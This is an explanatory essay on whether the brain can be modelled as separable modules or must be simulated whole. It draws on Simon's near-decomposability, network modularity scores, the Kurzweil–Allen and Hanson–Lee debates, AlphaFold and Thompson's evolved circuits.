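# Can the brain be modelled in separate parts, or must it be simulated whole?

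## What is being asked, and who has disagreed about it?

The human brain contains somewhat under 100 billion nerve cells, and for several decades neuroscientists have built computer models of small pieces of it. Some researchers expect this work to scale up because they think the brain consists of parts that do fairly simple jobs, each of which software could do with little computing power. Others think the brain's cells and circuits depend on one another so heavily that a model that leaves much out will fail to do what a brain does. The answer affects how much computing power it would take to reproduce human thought, and whether computing power is the main obstacle.

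### Neurons, wiring and "spaghetti"

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. Its branches, called dendrites, receive signals from other neurons. When the voltage across its membrane rises far enough, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second that runs down a long fibre called the axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where the spike usually triggers the release of a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses change in strength with use, and most neuroscientists think much of learning and memory consists of such changes.

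A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. To make one, researchers cut preserved tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices with an electron microscope and trace each cell from one slice to the next. But Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that electron microscopy captures very little about a cell's signalling chemicals, receptors and ion channels (the pores that let current through the membrane). Those molecules determine how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a neuron fires.

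A module is a group of components that interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the system. A car radio is a module, so a mechanic can swap it for another model without affecting the engine. Programmers try to write software in modules, and they criticize software without them as "spaghetti code". In such code, any part may jump to or alter any other, so nobody can safely rewrite one piece without checking all the rest. Calling the brain biological spaghetti means that what one cell or circuit does depends on so many others, through so many channels, that nobody could describe a piece on its own and replace it with something simpler.

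### Division and detail

The dispute mixes two separate questions. The first is whether the brain is made up of modules. The second is how much detail a model of each part needs. A model might track only whole neurons, or also the voltage in every branch of a neuron, the concentrations of chemicals, or single molecules.

Whether the brain divides into modules and whether its neurons can be simplified are separate questions. If a brain had distinct modules but its cells all relied on internal chemistry that no shortcut captures, engineers could study and test the modules one at a time, but running any of them would take a lot of computation. If every region influenced every other but the neurons merely added up their inputs and fired at a threshold, nobody could replace one region in isolation, yet the whole brain would take little computation per cell to run. Evidence that the wiring is tangled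 therefore doesn't show that neurons are complicated, or vice versa.

The standard reference on how much detail a brain model needs is still Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They argue that a model can omit fine detail where there is "scale separation", meaning that a system's larger, slower behaviour is not sensitive to what happens on the smaller, faster scale. For example, one can reproduce a computer chip's logic without modelling the currents in its transistors, but predicting the large swirls in a turbulent fluid requires simulating the small ones. In the brain, the cut-off might lie at the synapse, if a simple rule for its effect on signals could replace its chemistry, or lower down, if concentrations could replace individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom assume scale separation and do not claim to have shown it. They also mention a reason for doubt,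 that stimulating a single neuron can sometimes sway an animal's sensory decision. They accept that emulating a brain would be infeasible if no cut-off existed.

### Simulation, emulation and functional replacement

In ordinary usage, a simulation is any model running on a computer. Writers who contrast simulation with emulation use the word more narrowly, and Sandberg and Bostrom define the contrast mathematically. Suppose a system's state x(t) changes with inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X(t), update rule F and output rule G. The model is a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the system, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It is also an emulation if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A table listing the right response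 to every history of inputs would be a simulation but not an emulation.

The strict definition is hard to meet because chaos would stop any model from tracking a real brain's outputs for long. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until two copies diverge, and even three connected neurons can behave this way. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that a model's errors stay below the level of the brain's own noise. Brains work despite this noise, so such a model would behave as the original might have behaved.

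Zanichelli and colleagues make the same distinction and illustrate it with a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. Whether a model counts as an emulation is also separate from how good it is, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a quantity to measure afterwards, against recordings from the animal.

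A third, less demanding kind of model is a functional replacement, which does the same job as a brain, or a part of one, by any internal means. It need not match any particular brain's outputs. A pocket calculator, for example, can replace a clerk's arithmetic without working the way the clerk's brain does. *Brain vs. Machine*, an essay by the biologist Dennis Bray (2011), centres on the difference between replacement and emulation. Bray granted that machines might match human performance in any specified intellectual task except sentience within a decade, but he thought science was "still in the dark ages" on reproducing a working human brain. These two views are compatible, yet much of the public argument comes from people defending replacement against objections to emulation, or the reverse.

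### The complexity brake and the small genome

In the best-known exchange, in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*. It criticised Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who had forecast that machine intelligence would far exceed human intelligence by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. That software would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a method of duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves did not expect any of these approaches to produce the software in time.

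They countered the hope of rapid understanding with what they called the complexity brake. *Existential risk from AI* reproduced their argument that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need "more and more specialized knowledge" to describe it, and their theories become more elaborate. Their main example was the brain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) highlighted their observation that closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. They also argued against duplicating the brain by comparing it to a bird. As Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* relayed, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one must also know how the parts work together.

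The brake is mainly a claim about the pace of science. Variation among neurons gives scientists more to measure, but it doesn't show whether those neurons form modules. The neuroscientist Christof Koch later tied the worry more closely to structure by counting the ways a system's parts can interact.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, argued that the brain cannot be as varied as Allen and Greaves supposed, because its design has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each carrying two bits, for a total of roughly 800 million bytes. Much of this is repetitive, and Kurzweil's 2005 book, excerpted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, puts the brain's design information at 30 to 100 million bytes after compression. So little information can specify so large an organ only by reusing the same patterns.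 Kurzweil wrote that the cerebellum, a region involved in skilled movement, repeats a module of four neuron types about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times.

Kurzweil had already made this argument a year earlier, in a quarrel with the biologist PZ Myers. The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) traces the quarrel to a talk Kurzweil gave at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) objected that the size of a seed does not limit the complexity of what grows from it, because development and experience keep adding information. Similarly, you can't tell how much software people have written for a processor by counting its transistors. Myers accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays. But each pyramidal neuron (the most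 common large cell type in the cortex) also differs from its neighbours in shape and connections, and the genome does not specify those differences. In his view, a cortex of identical copies would not work.

The two agreed on the facts more than their tone suggests. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil himself estimates that the data describing the brain's connections are a million times larger than the genome, or hundreds of trillions of bytes. He attributes the difference to growth that starts out partly random and then organises itself through experience. The remaining dispute is whether modellers can get the extra information by letting an artificial system learn or must measure it in a real brain. Learning might be enough to produce a system that thinks in a generally human way, but it could not copy a particular person, since another run of the same process would produce somebody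 else.

Kurzweil's genome argument also shows less than he wanted about whether the brain can be divided and how much detail a simulation needs. A system with a short description doesn't have to be easy to split or take little computation to simulate. The equations of fluid flow fit on a line or two, yet they describe turbulence, which Sandberg and Bostrom give as an example of a system with no scale separation.

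The dispute had more than two sides. Allen and Greaves had attacked the idea of simulating a brain without understanding it, and Kurzweil disowned that idea too. In a passage quoted in the Overcoming Bias post *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, he says he wants to learn how types of neuron work and how "functional modules" connect, and then use those methods in AI. But the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote the post, expected understanding of the brain's organisation to come slowly, so he thought copying the brain was more likely to succeed first. He argued that the brain is a robust signal processor, so a copy should need far less than the full chemistry. Timothy B. Lee had disputed that step in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, where he saw no reason to think that anyone would ever reduce a neuron to a tractable model.

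### One synapse, one line of code

Bray and Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, had argued over the same step in person at the 2010 Singularity Summit. The journalist Stephen Baker, who was in the audience, wrote in *Singularity* that Bray spent half an hour on the workings of a single cell and its remaining mysteries, then asked how anyone could model machines on something so poorly understood. Sejnowski showed a computer simulation of a synapse releasing its chemical signal. He agreed that the complexity was daunting, but said incomplete models are useful because they expose what is missing.

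Bray put the objection most sharply in his essay. He found it fatuous to represent a synapse, which contains many hundreds of kinds of protein, with a single line of code. Most of the omissions he lists are details, such as how molecules are made and replaced, and how synapses grow and shrink during learning. But he also names diffusing hormones, oxygen and blood flow, which affect whether the brain can be modelled in parts because they reach many cells at once without following the wiring. His argument is weakened by not showing which omissions would change what the brain does, since a model of a computer chip can leave out nearly all of the chip's physics and still calculate correctly.

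In 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, and Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project in Lausanne, called it a hoax. *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* (Sejnowski, 2010) explains that Modha's neurons were bare cell bodies with simplified spikes, while Markram's had full branching dendrites and ion channels. Sejnowski wrote that simple models may discard something essential and that detailed ones require a nearly endless list of facts, many of them unknown. He wanted the two groups to compare their models directly. At the time neither model behaved like a cat, despite the greater detail in Markram's. Both produced activity closer to sleep or epilepsy, and both lacked senses, muscles and several essential brain structures.

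### What each side predicts about computation

Kurzweil, in *The Singularity*, puts the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. This treats a synapse as one simple operation, much as Bray complained. Kurzweil also expects to need less computation than this, because he holds that a whole brain region is often simpler to model than the neurons inside it. If he is right, a working replacement could be built without modelling most of the cells.

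His figure works out to 200,000 calculations per second for each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues get a similar number for their simplest model, which treats the cell as a single point. Their low estimate, for a mouse neuron modelled this way, is 0.3 million floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s, the usual measure of computing speed). Their high estimate, for a model that divides the cell into five compartments, is 4 million FLOP/s, about thirteen times as much.

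Sandberg and Bostrom rank brain models on eleven levels, from abstract information processing to quantum interactions, and the computing power required rises steeply with the level of detail. In an informal poll, most participants in their workshop placed the necessary detail between level 4, networks of spiking neurons, and level 6, which adds the concentrations of chemicals in each compartment. Two thought that coarser models might be enough. Two others suspected that a first emulation would need elements from levels 8 and 9, which include the states and positions of protein complexes.

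The sceptics offer no estimate of their own. If Bray is right about synapses, the requirement lies somewhere far down that scale. But he also thought that a network of any size would do nothing useful until its builders could give it something equivalent to development and learning, and Allen and Greaves likewise thought the bottleneck was understanding. On their view, faster computers alone would not be enough. Later events give them some support. Modha and Markram, who agreed on little else, both expected computers to be able to simulate a human brain by about 2019. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 researchers had run simulations approaching human scale, but with simplified neurons and only as tests of feasibility.

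Whether the brain can be divided also affects the hardware a simulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the bandwidth between processors now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing speed does. A brain made of modules would need less bandwidth, because most signals would pass between cells simulated on the same processor. A tangled brain would require every processor to keep exchanging data with every other, even if each neuron were as simple as Kurzweil's estimate assumes.

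## When can a system be split into parts, and what does splitting save?

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962) gave the standard account of how the parts of a system can affect one another and still be worth treating separately. He called such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, its behaviour depends only on the others' totals or averages, not on how those totals are spread within them.

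Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the cubicles all have different temperatures. A few hours later the cubicles within any one room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ, and after several days the whole building is at one temperature. Once the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change.

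To put this in mathematical form, one can write down how fast heat flows between every two cubicles per degree of difference, and arrange the numbers in a square table with cubicles from the same room side by side. The large numbers then fall in blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and everything outside the blocks is zero or very small. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had already shown that linear systems with a table like this act as a set of independent subsystems plus an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem. (In a linear system, the rate of change of each variable is a weighted sum of the variables.)

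Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, restate the theorem in terms of the error a modeller will accept. However small that error, two approximations stay within it if the coupling between blocks is weak enough. The first is to ignore the links between blocks up to some time T. The second is to track each block's total with a small model that has one variable per block. After T, that total is enough to recover every variable inside the block, because by then the variables keep fixed proportions to one another.

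### Four cubicles in a row

Suppose four cubicles stand in a row, with temperatures x1 to x4. The first two share a room, and so do the last two. Heat passes between cubicles in the same room at rate 1, and through the wall between the second and third cubicles at rate e. The equations are:

dx1/dt = x2 − x1

dx2/dt = (x1 − x2) + e(x3 − x2)

dx3/dt = e(x2 − x3) + (x4 − x3)

dx4/dt = x3 − x4

Every solution is a sum of four temperature patterns. One is a uniform temperature, which never changes because no heat leaves the building. The other three fade exponentially, at rates 2, 1 + e + √(1 + e²) and 1 + e − √(1 + e²). A simplified model keeps only the average temperature of each room. In this model, the difference between the two averages shrinks at rate e. The table compares the full equations with the simplified model when the cubicles start at 80, 40, 20 and 0 degrees.

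| | e = 0.01 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero rates | 0.00995, 2, 2.01 | 0.59, 2, 3.41 |
| Cubicle temperatures at time 3 | 59.5, 59.2, 10.8, 10.5 | 41.5, 37.7, 32.3, 28.5 |
| True difference between room averages at time 3 | 48.7 | 9.2 |
| Difference in the one-number-per-room model | 48.5 | 2.5 |

With e = 0.01, temperatures within each room even out at a rate near 2, while the temperatures of the two rooms converge at a rate near 0.01, about 200 times more slowly. The simplified model is still accurate at time 100, when the cubicles are at 44.3, 44.2, 25.8 and 25.7 degrees and the model gives 44.2 and 25.8 for the rooms.

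With e = 1, the slowest pattern fades only 3.4 times more slowly than the next one. The cubicles in a room never even out ahead of the building as a whole, and in the slowest pattern the temperature gap within each room stays at about 70% of the gap across the wall, so describing each room with one number gives the wrong answer. Once only the slowest pattern is left, a single number can track how far it has faded, but that number describes all four cubicles at once, so it doesn't split the system into parts. Yu and colleagues point out that reductions of this kind are hard to interpret because they mix all the original variables and lose the pattern of connections.

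### How weak must the coupling be?

No single threshold for weak coupling works for every system. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, found that the accuracy of the approximation depends on the strongest coupling between blocks and on properties of the blocks themselves. Iwasaki and Bhandari, in *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, give two conditions for using one variable per block. Each block needs one pattern that fades more slowly than its others, and the slowest pattern of every block must outlast all the remaining patterns in every block. One block that settles slowly can therefore make the approximation inaccurate for the whole system. Yu and colleagues think there is little reason to expect large, varied networks to meet such a uniform condition on their own.

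Yu and colleagues propose a test that looks at one candidate part at a time. It uses a walker that moves at random along the network's connections. A group of nodes is a good part, over a given span of time, if the walker tends to stay inside it and its starting point within the group soon stops affecting where it is likely to be. Groups may overlap, and some nodes may belong to none. Yu and colleagues tried the test on a standard model of a power grid, built from three copies of a smaller grid with a few extra links, and it found the three copies. When they replaced one copy with a single variable, the rest of the simulated grid behaved much as before, but replacing an arbitrarily chosen region caused large errors.

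The original theorem also covers only linear systems, whereas a neuron that fires at a threshold is nonlinear. Bousquet and Slotine (2015), in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*, extended the idea to nonlinear systems, provided that the effect of each module's starting state fades exponentially when the module runs on its own. They modelled a building with two rooms on each of two floors and an air conditioner with miswired thermostats, which pushed two rooms' temperatures apart. They calculated that the modular approximation is guaranteed to hold if the coupling between floors is weaker than a critical strength of about 0.2. At half that strength, the building behaved as expected. At two and a half times the critical strength, it had several possible resting states, which the approximation had not predicted, and at five times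 it was often unstable. Ordinary heat flow would not have caused this, because it always reduces temperature differences. Brain circuits contain amplifying feedback, so moderate coupling between their modules could produce behaviour that no module shows alone.

Bousquet and Slotine also qualify Simon's claim that modules affect one another only in aggregate. Weak coupling doesn't guarantee this, because the settled value of each variable in a module can still have its own effect on other modules. For modules to interact only in aggregate, the links between them must also carry few independent signals. A bundle of nerve fibres that each carry a different signal would fail this condition, however weak each fibre's effect is.

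Simon accepted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems, but he thought they were common in nature. He had to loosen his definition to include economies, where consumption is strongly linked to most other sectors. He also noted that nerve cells, like telephone wires, are unusual in allowing strong and specific interactions over long distances. In most physical systems, things that interact strongly sit close together, so one can find the parts by looking, but in a brain one has to trace the connections. Simon conceded that complex systems that are not nearly decomposable might be underrepresented in science because people find them so hard to understand.

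### Scoring a division of a network

Testing for near-decomposability requires knowing how strongly the variables affect one another, and for most networks researchers have only a list of connections. In 2004 Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, proposed a score that needs nothing more. They called it modularity, and the usual symbol is Q. For a network divided into groups,

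Q = Σ [ w/m − (d/2m)² ],

where the sum runs over the groups, m is the number of connections in the network, w is the number inside the group, and d is the number of connection ends attached to the group's nodes. The first term is the share of connections that fall inside the group. The second is the share expected if the same connection ends were joined up at random. Q is 0 for a division no better than chance and approaches 1 for many well-separated groups.

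The four cubicles have three connections. If all three count equally, each room has one connection inside it and three of the six connection ends, so Q = 2 × (1/3 − 1/4), or about 0.17. If the connection through the wall counts for only 0.01, the total is 2.01 and Q = 2 × (1/2.01 − 1/4), or 0.495. That is close to the maximum of 0.5 for two rooms, since McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) show in *Modularity and random graphs* that a division into k groups cannot score above 1 − 1/k. Yet dividing by room still scores highest when all connections are equal, even though one number per room then gives badly wrong predictions. So a positive Q, or a clear best division, is not evidence that a system is nearly decomposable.

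Newman and Girvan reported that networks with strong groups typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. In one test, they applied their method to friendships in a university karate club that later split in two over a fee dispute. The best version of the method identified both factions without error from the friendships alone, and this division scored about 0.4.

The score has several known weaknesses that matter for brain maps. Fortunato and Barthélemy found in *Resolution limit in community detection* that the highest-scoring division can miss small modules even when they are unmistakable. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) illustrate this in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* with 24 clusters of five nodes. Every node connects to every other node in its cluster, and single connections join the clusters in a ring. Treating each cluster as a module gives Q = 0.8674,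 but merging neighbouring clusters in pairs gives 0.8712. Merging two groups raises Q whenever they share more connections than would be expected by chance. Here, about 0.92 connections would be expected between two neighbouring clusters, so the one real connection is enough. In a larger network the expected number is lower, and larger modules can be missed in the same way.

A single mistaken connection can also change which division is best, though it hardly changes the value of Q. McDiarmid and Skerman describe two groups joined by one connection. The best division keeps the groups together if the connection is present and separates them if it is absent. Many other divisions also often score almost as high as the best one. Good and colleagues calculate that in a network with 20 similar modules, wrongly merging two of them lowers Q by at most 0.005, and that there are at least 2¹⁹ (about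 524,000) such near-best divisions. In three real networks of chemical reactions in cells, they found that high-scoring divisions differed in what the largest modules contained.

Random networks can also have a high Q. McDiarmid and Skerman show that the best division of a large random network has a Q close to 1 if nodes have one connection or fewer on average, because the network falls into many small pieces. With more connections, the best Q declines roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the average number of connections per node. A high Q for a brain map therefore means little until researchers compare it with the best Q for random networks of similar size and density. Comparing it with random divisions of the same map is not enough, because those have a Q below zero on average in any network.

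Finally, Q is based on the number of connections, not on what flows through them. Yu and colleagues found that their random-walk test picks out the citric acid cycle in a diagram of a cell's chemistry. The cycle is a loop of reactions central to how cells obtain energy, and most methods for finding densely connected groups miss it because a loop has few connections for its size.

### Koch's count of possible groupings

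Koch (2012), in *Modular Biological Complexity*, used modularity in an argument about whether the brain can be understood. He objected to forecasts that computers would simulate a human brain within a decade and that people would then understand it. He argued that living systems have huge numbers of dissimilar components, and that understanding them completely requires examining a large fraction of the interactions between those components, by experiment or by computation.

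In Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar explains how Koch estimated the size of the task using the Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide n things into groups. Three components allow five divisions: all together, all apart, or any one alone with the other two paired. Ten components allow 115,975. The sending side of a single synapse contains about 1,000 kinds of protein, and Koch assumed 2 million neurons in a region of visual cortex. He calculated that covering all the groupings of those neurons would take on the order of 10 million years, even if technology kept improving at the pace of computer chips. He thought modules would make the task manageable, because researchers could study each module and then the interactions between modules. For example, ten components in two modules of five allow 52 groupings within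 each module and two ways to arrange the modules, for a total of 106.

Koch's count applies when every grouping has to be tested, which a simulation doesn't do. At each step, a simulation updates each component using the components that act on it directly, so the work grows with the number of components and connections. The four cubicles can be grouped in 15 ways, but one step of the simulation calculates only three heat flows. Ten components that all affect one another form 45 pairs. Even if each of Koch's 2 million neurons were connected to every other, there would be about 2 trillion pairs, which is a lot to compute but far fewer than the Bell number of groupings.

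The argument is stronger when applied to discovering the rules. Koch contrasted the brain with an ideal gas, whose molecules are all alike, so one law of interaction covers every pair. The brain has many kinds of component, and modellers need to know how each kind affects the others. Jogalekar adds that two neurons and two proteins might not behave as one would expect from two neurons and one protein. If a component had 20 on-off inputs and its response to each combination were unrelated to the rest, researchers would need to measure about a million responses. How often brain components behave this way is an empirical question. Where a known equation governs the response, as with the voltage across a membrane, researchers can also use it for combinations that nobody has tested.

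A huge number of possibilities is a serious obstacle only if nothing guides the search. Koch's own remedy of dividing neurons into modules would also be hopeless if every grouping had to be checked, because the number of ways to divide n neurons is the nth Bell number. But algorithms routinely find high-scoring divisions of large networks after examining a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

Simon illustrated this with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time and needs about 500. Separability helps in the same way when someone is trying to work out how a brain functions or fit a model to recordings from one. It makes much less difference to the computation needed to run a model whose rules are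 already known.

### Modular does not mean cheap

A gas also shows that a system can be described simply without being made of modules. In a thin gas, no group of molecules interacts much more strongly with its own members than with the rest, so Simon would say that the gas decomposes only into single molecules. Yet physicists can calculate its pressure from its temperature, volume and amount, because the pressure depends only on averages over an enormous number of similar molecules. How much this saves depends on what one wants to know, since predicting each molecule's path would still require following all of them.

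Repetition can also make a system's description short, and Simon listed it separately from weak connections between parts. He gave the example of a square of 64 letters that can be described in 35 symbols because the same blocks of letters recur. Kurzweil's argument from the small genome relies on such repetition, but copies of the same design could still be densely connected to one another.

Conversely, a system can be modular even though its modules each take a lot of computation to simulate. Suppose two rooms full of turbulent air share a thick wall. A modeller can simulate each room separately for a while, but still has to track the small swirls inside each one. One thermometer per room was enough in Simon's building only because each room settled to a single temperature. Bousquet and Slotine's theorem similarly requires modules whose behaviour stops depending on their starting state.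 A brain module that stores memories doesn't meet this condition, because its later behaviour depends on what happened to it earlier. Such a module could have a sharp boundary and few outside connections and still need a model with many variables.

In the four-cubicle example with e = 0.01, cutting the building into rooms removes one of the three heat flows from each simulation step. Replacing each room with a single number halves the number of variables. It also makes the fast changes inside the rooms irrelevant, so the simulation can take steps about 200 times longer. Together, these reduce the number of variable updates about 400-fold. If the activity in a brain's modules does not settle into a state that a few numbers can summarise, splitting the brain would give only the first, much smaller saving.

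## Does evolution produce separable parts?

Engineers divide their designs into modules partly to make them easier to understand. Natural selection doesn't require understanding, so evolved systems might lack any simple structure that a modeller could exploit. Timothy B. Lee and Robin Hanson argued about this on their blogs in January 2011, and The Dish's *A Human Brain Of Ones and Zeros?* (2011) relayed the exchange. Experiments with artificial evolution help show who is right.

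### Designers and signals

Hanson had predicted on the podcast EconTalk that people would scan human brains and run copies of them on computers. Lee thought Hanson had been misled by how easily one computer can imitate another. An emulator can play old console games on a PC because the console's designers wrote a specification listing the aspects of the machine that matter. Any program that follows it will behave exactly like the console for as long as it runs. Nobody wrote a specification for the brain, so modellers have to guess what to leave out, and Lee thought some of the omitted details would always affect the result. Small errors in each model neuron would then compound across the brain, as small errors in a weather model eventually ruin the forecast.

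The weather comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Lee wanted. A good weather model still produces realistic storms after it has diverged from the real weather, and Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard for emulation allows a brain model to diverge from its original in the same way. One of Lee's readers commented that it hardly mattered what a copy chose for breakfast three months later. The model would fail if errors pushed it into activity that no healthy brain shows, and experiments are needed to find out whether small errors do that in the cortex.

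Hanson argued in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that selection over millions of years had given brains the kind of structure that Lee credited to designers. A signal processor is a physical system that maintains a particular relation between its inputs and outputs. It always has far more physical variables than signals. In a telephone wire, for example, the voltage carries the message, while the wire's temperature and the positions of its atoms do not. If those other variables interfered with the signal, the output would no longer depend on the input in the right way. So any working signal processor, evolved or designed, must keep its signals largely independent of its other physical variables. The weather processes no signals and has no such separation. Hanson made an exception for processors that use random noise.

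On this view, a modeller only has to identify the signals in each part of the brain and work out how that part turns inputs into outputs. Hanson pointed out that people still function after a blow to the head, or on drugs that interfere with the chemicals neurons use to signal. Artificial ears, which about 200,000 people had by then, also work without simulating the physics of a natural ear. Hanson was mainly interested in replacing human workers, and he thought a model that worked like a brain on mild drugs would be good enough for most jobs.

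The evidence from drugs shows only that brains tolerate some disturbances. But a modest dose of anaesthetic makes a person unconscious, so modellers still have to find out which chemical variables matter. Hanson's argument also concerns how much detail a model needs, not whether the brain divides into modules.

Lee, in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, objected that Hanson had changed his position. On the podcast, Hanson had seemed to say that scanning a brain would make understanding it unnecessary, but Lee argued that finding the brain's key signals requires understanding it in some detail. He considered artificial ears a poor precedent, because engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electricity, while nobody knew how to build a device that does what a brain does. He added that evolution doesn't select for systems that are easy to analyse, so brains probably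 have at least some features that computers can't simulate efficiently. He didn't rule out human-like AI, but in the comments he expected it to come from understanding how the brain works at a high level and writing new software to do the same, which would be a functional replacement.

Hanson answered that he needed only a decent signal-processing model of each type of cell, and that good models of some types already existed. That narrowed the disagreement to whether such models are possible for all the other types.

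### Protein folding and AlphaFold

Lee's main example in his rejoinder was protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Biologists knew the sequences of many proteins and much about their chemistry, yet they struggled to calculate the shapes. Computer scientists class the general problem as NP-hard, which means that every known method for solving all cases takes time that grows explosively with the length of the chain. Lee concluded that even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within his readers' lifetimes. He thought a brain's behaviour might likewise not be computable, even with a perfect brain scan and a detailed understanding of neurons.

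In November 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network built by the AI company DeepMind, predicted most of the protein shapes in a blind contest about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. It predicts shapes without simulating the folding, using what it learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had already determined. It also compares each protein with related ones from other species, because amino acids that touch in the folded shape tend to change together as species evolve.

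Lee's readers spotted the gap in his argument at the time. One pointed out that NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and that many NP-hard problems are easy on average, which Lee accepted as an important caveat. Another noted that real proteins don't solve the worst cases either. Simulating a biological process generally takes time roughly proportional to the number of atoms, though each atom may require too much computation for the simulation to be practical. The same applies to a brain, which may take a great deal of computation to simulate without being intractable in the sense Lee had in mind.

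Hanson's answer to the protein-folding example was that proteins don't process signals and so lack the separation that makes brains easy to model. AlphaFold also weakens that answer, because it predicts protein structures with far less computation than simulating the folding would take. But AlphaFold predicts the result of folding without emulating the process, and it learned from a huge set of solved examples, each with a more or less fixed answer. Nobody has thousands of scanned brains matched with records of what their owners went on to do, and a brain's response depends on everything it has learned. AlphaFold therefore makes it more plausible that a learned model could stand in for a neuron or a small circuit, whose inputs and outputs researchers can record many times. It gives much less reason to expect a similar shortcut for predicting the behaviour of a particular person's brain.

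### A circuit that evolved on one chip

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes what selection does with electronics when no designer restricts it. Thompson used a chip with cells and connections that software can rearrange, and let evolution configure a square of 100 cells. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. Many people thought this was impossible. The circuit had no clock to time the tones with, and each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones' cycles.

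A program started with 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits each. It loaded each one onto the real chip, scored how much the output differed between the two tones, and bred the next generation from the better configurations, with random changes. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant voltage. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect.

Thompson then held cells at fixed values to find out which ones mattered, and only 32 did. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case much worse. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. A wiring diagram would not have shown this, just as a connectome doesn't show hormones that spread between cells. The circuit was also full of feedback loops and wasn't modular, which didn't surprise Thompson, since nothing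 in the experiment favoured a modular layout.

Thompson and Layzell later found more order than the layout suggests. In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999), they divided the working cells into three parts. They could explain how two of them turned a brief difference in the first part's oscillations into a steady output, and they reproduced this in simulation. The cells with no wired path seemed to fine-tune the delays on signals passing nearby.

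The researchers could not work out how the first part worked. The circuit responded to the length of each pulse in the tone, but they could detect no activity in it during a pulse. Neither a digital simulation of the whole circuit nor a copy built from separate chips could tell the tones apart. Their best guess was that some unidentified stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. So the circuit did divide into parts, at least roughly, but the models failed because one part relied on physics below the level of logic gates.

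### Circuits that had to work in many conditions

The first experiment did not penalise circuits for relying on such physics, because every test used the same corner of the same chip. The finished circuit worked across the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but made errors outside that range. When Thompson moved it to another part of the chip, its score dropped by about 7%, but another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

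Even chips of the same model differ enough to matter. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one simple oscillator onto four modern chips of the same type and measured frequencies between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz. They also describe Thompson's remedy, the Evolvatron, which exposed each candidate circuit to controlled changes in its surroundings during evolution. Thompson further evolved the final population from his first experiment on five chips, which he kept at different extremes of temperature, power supply and other conditions. Some robustness evolved in four cases out of five.

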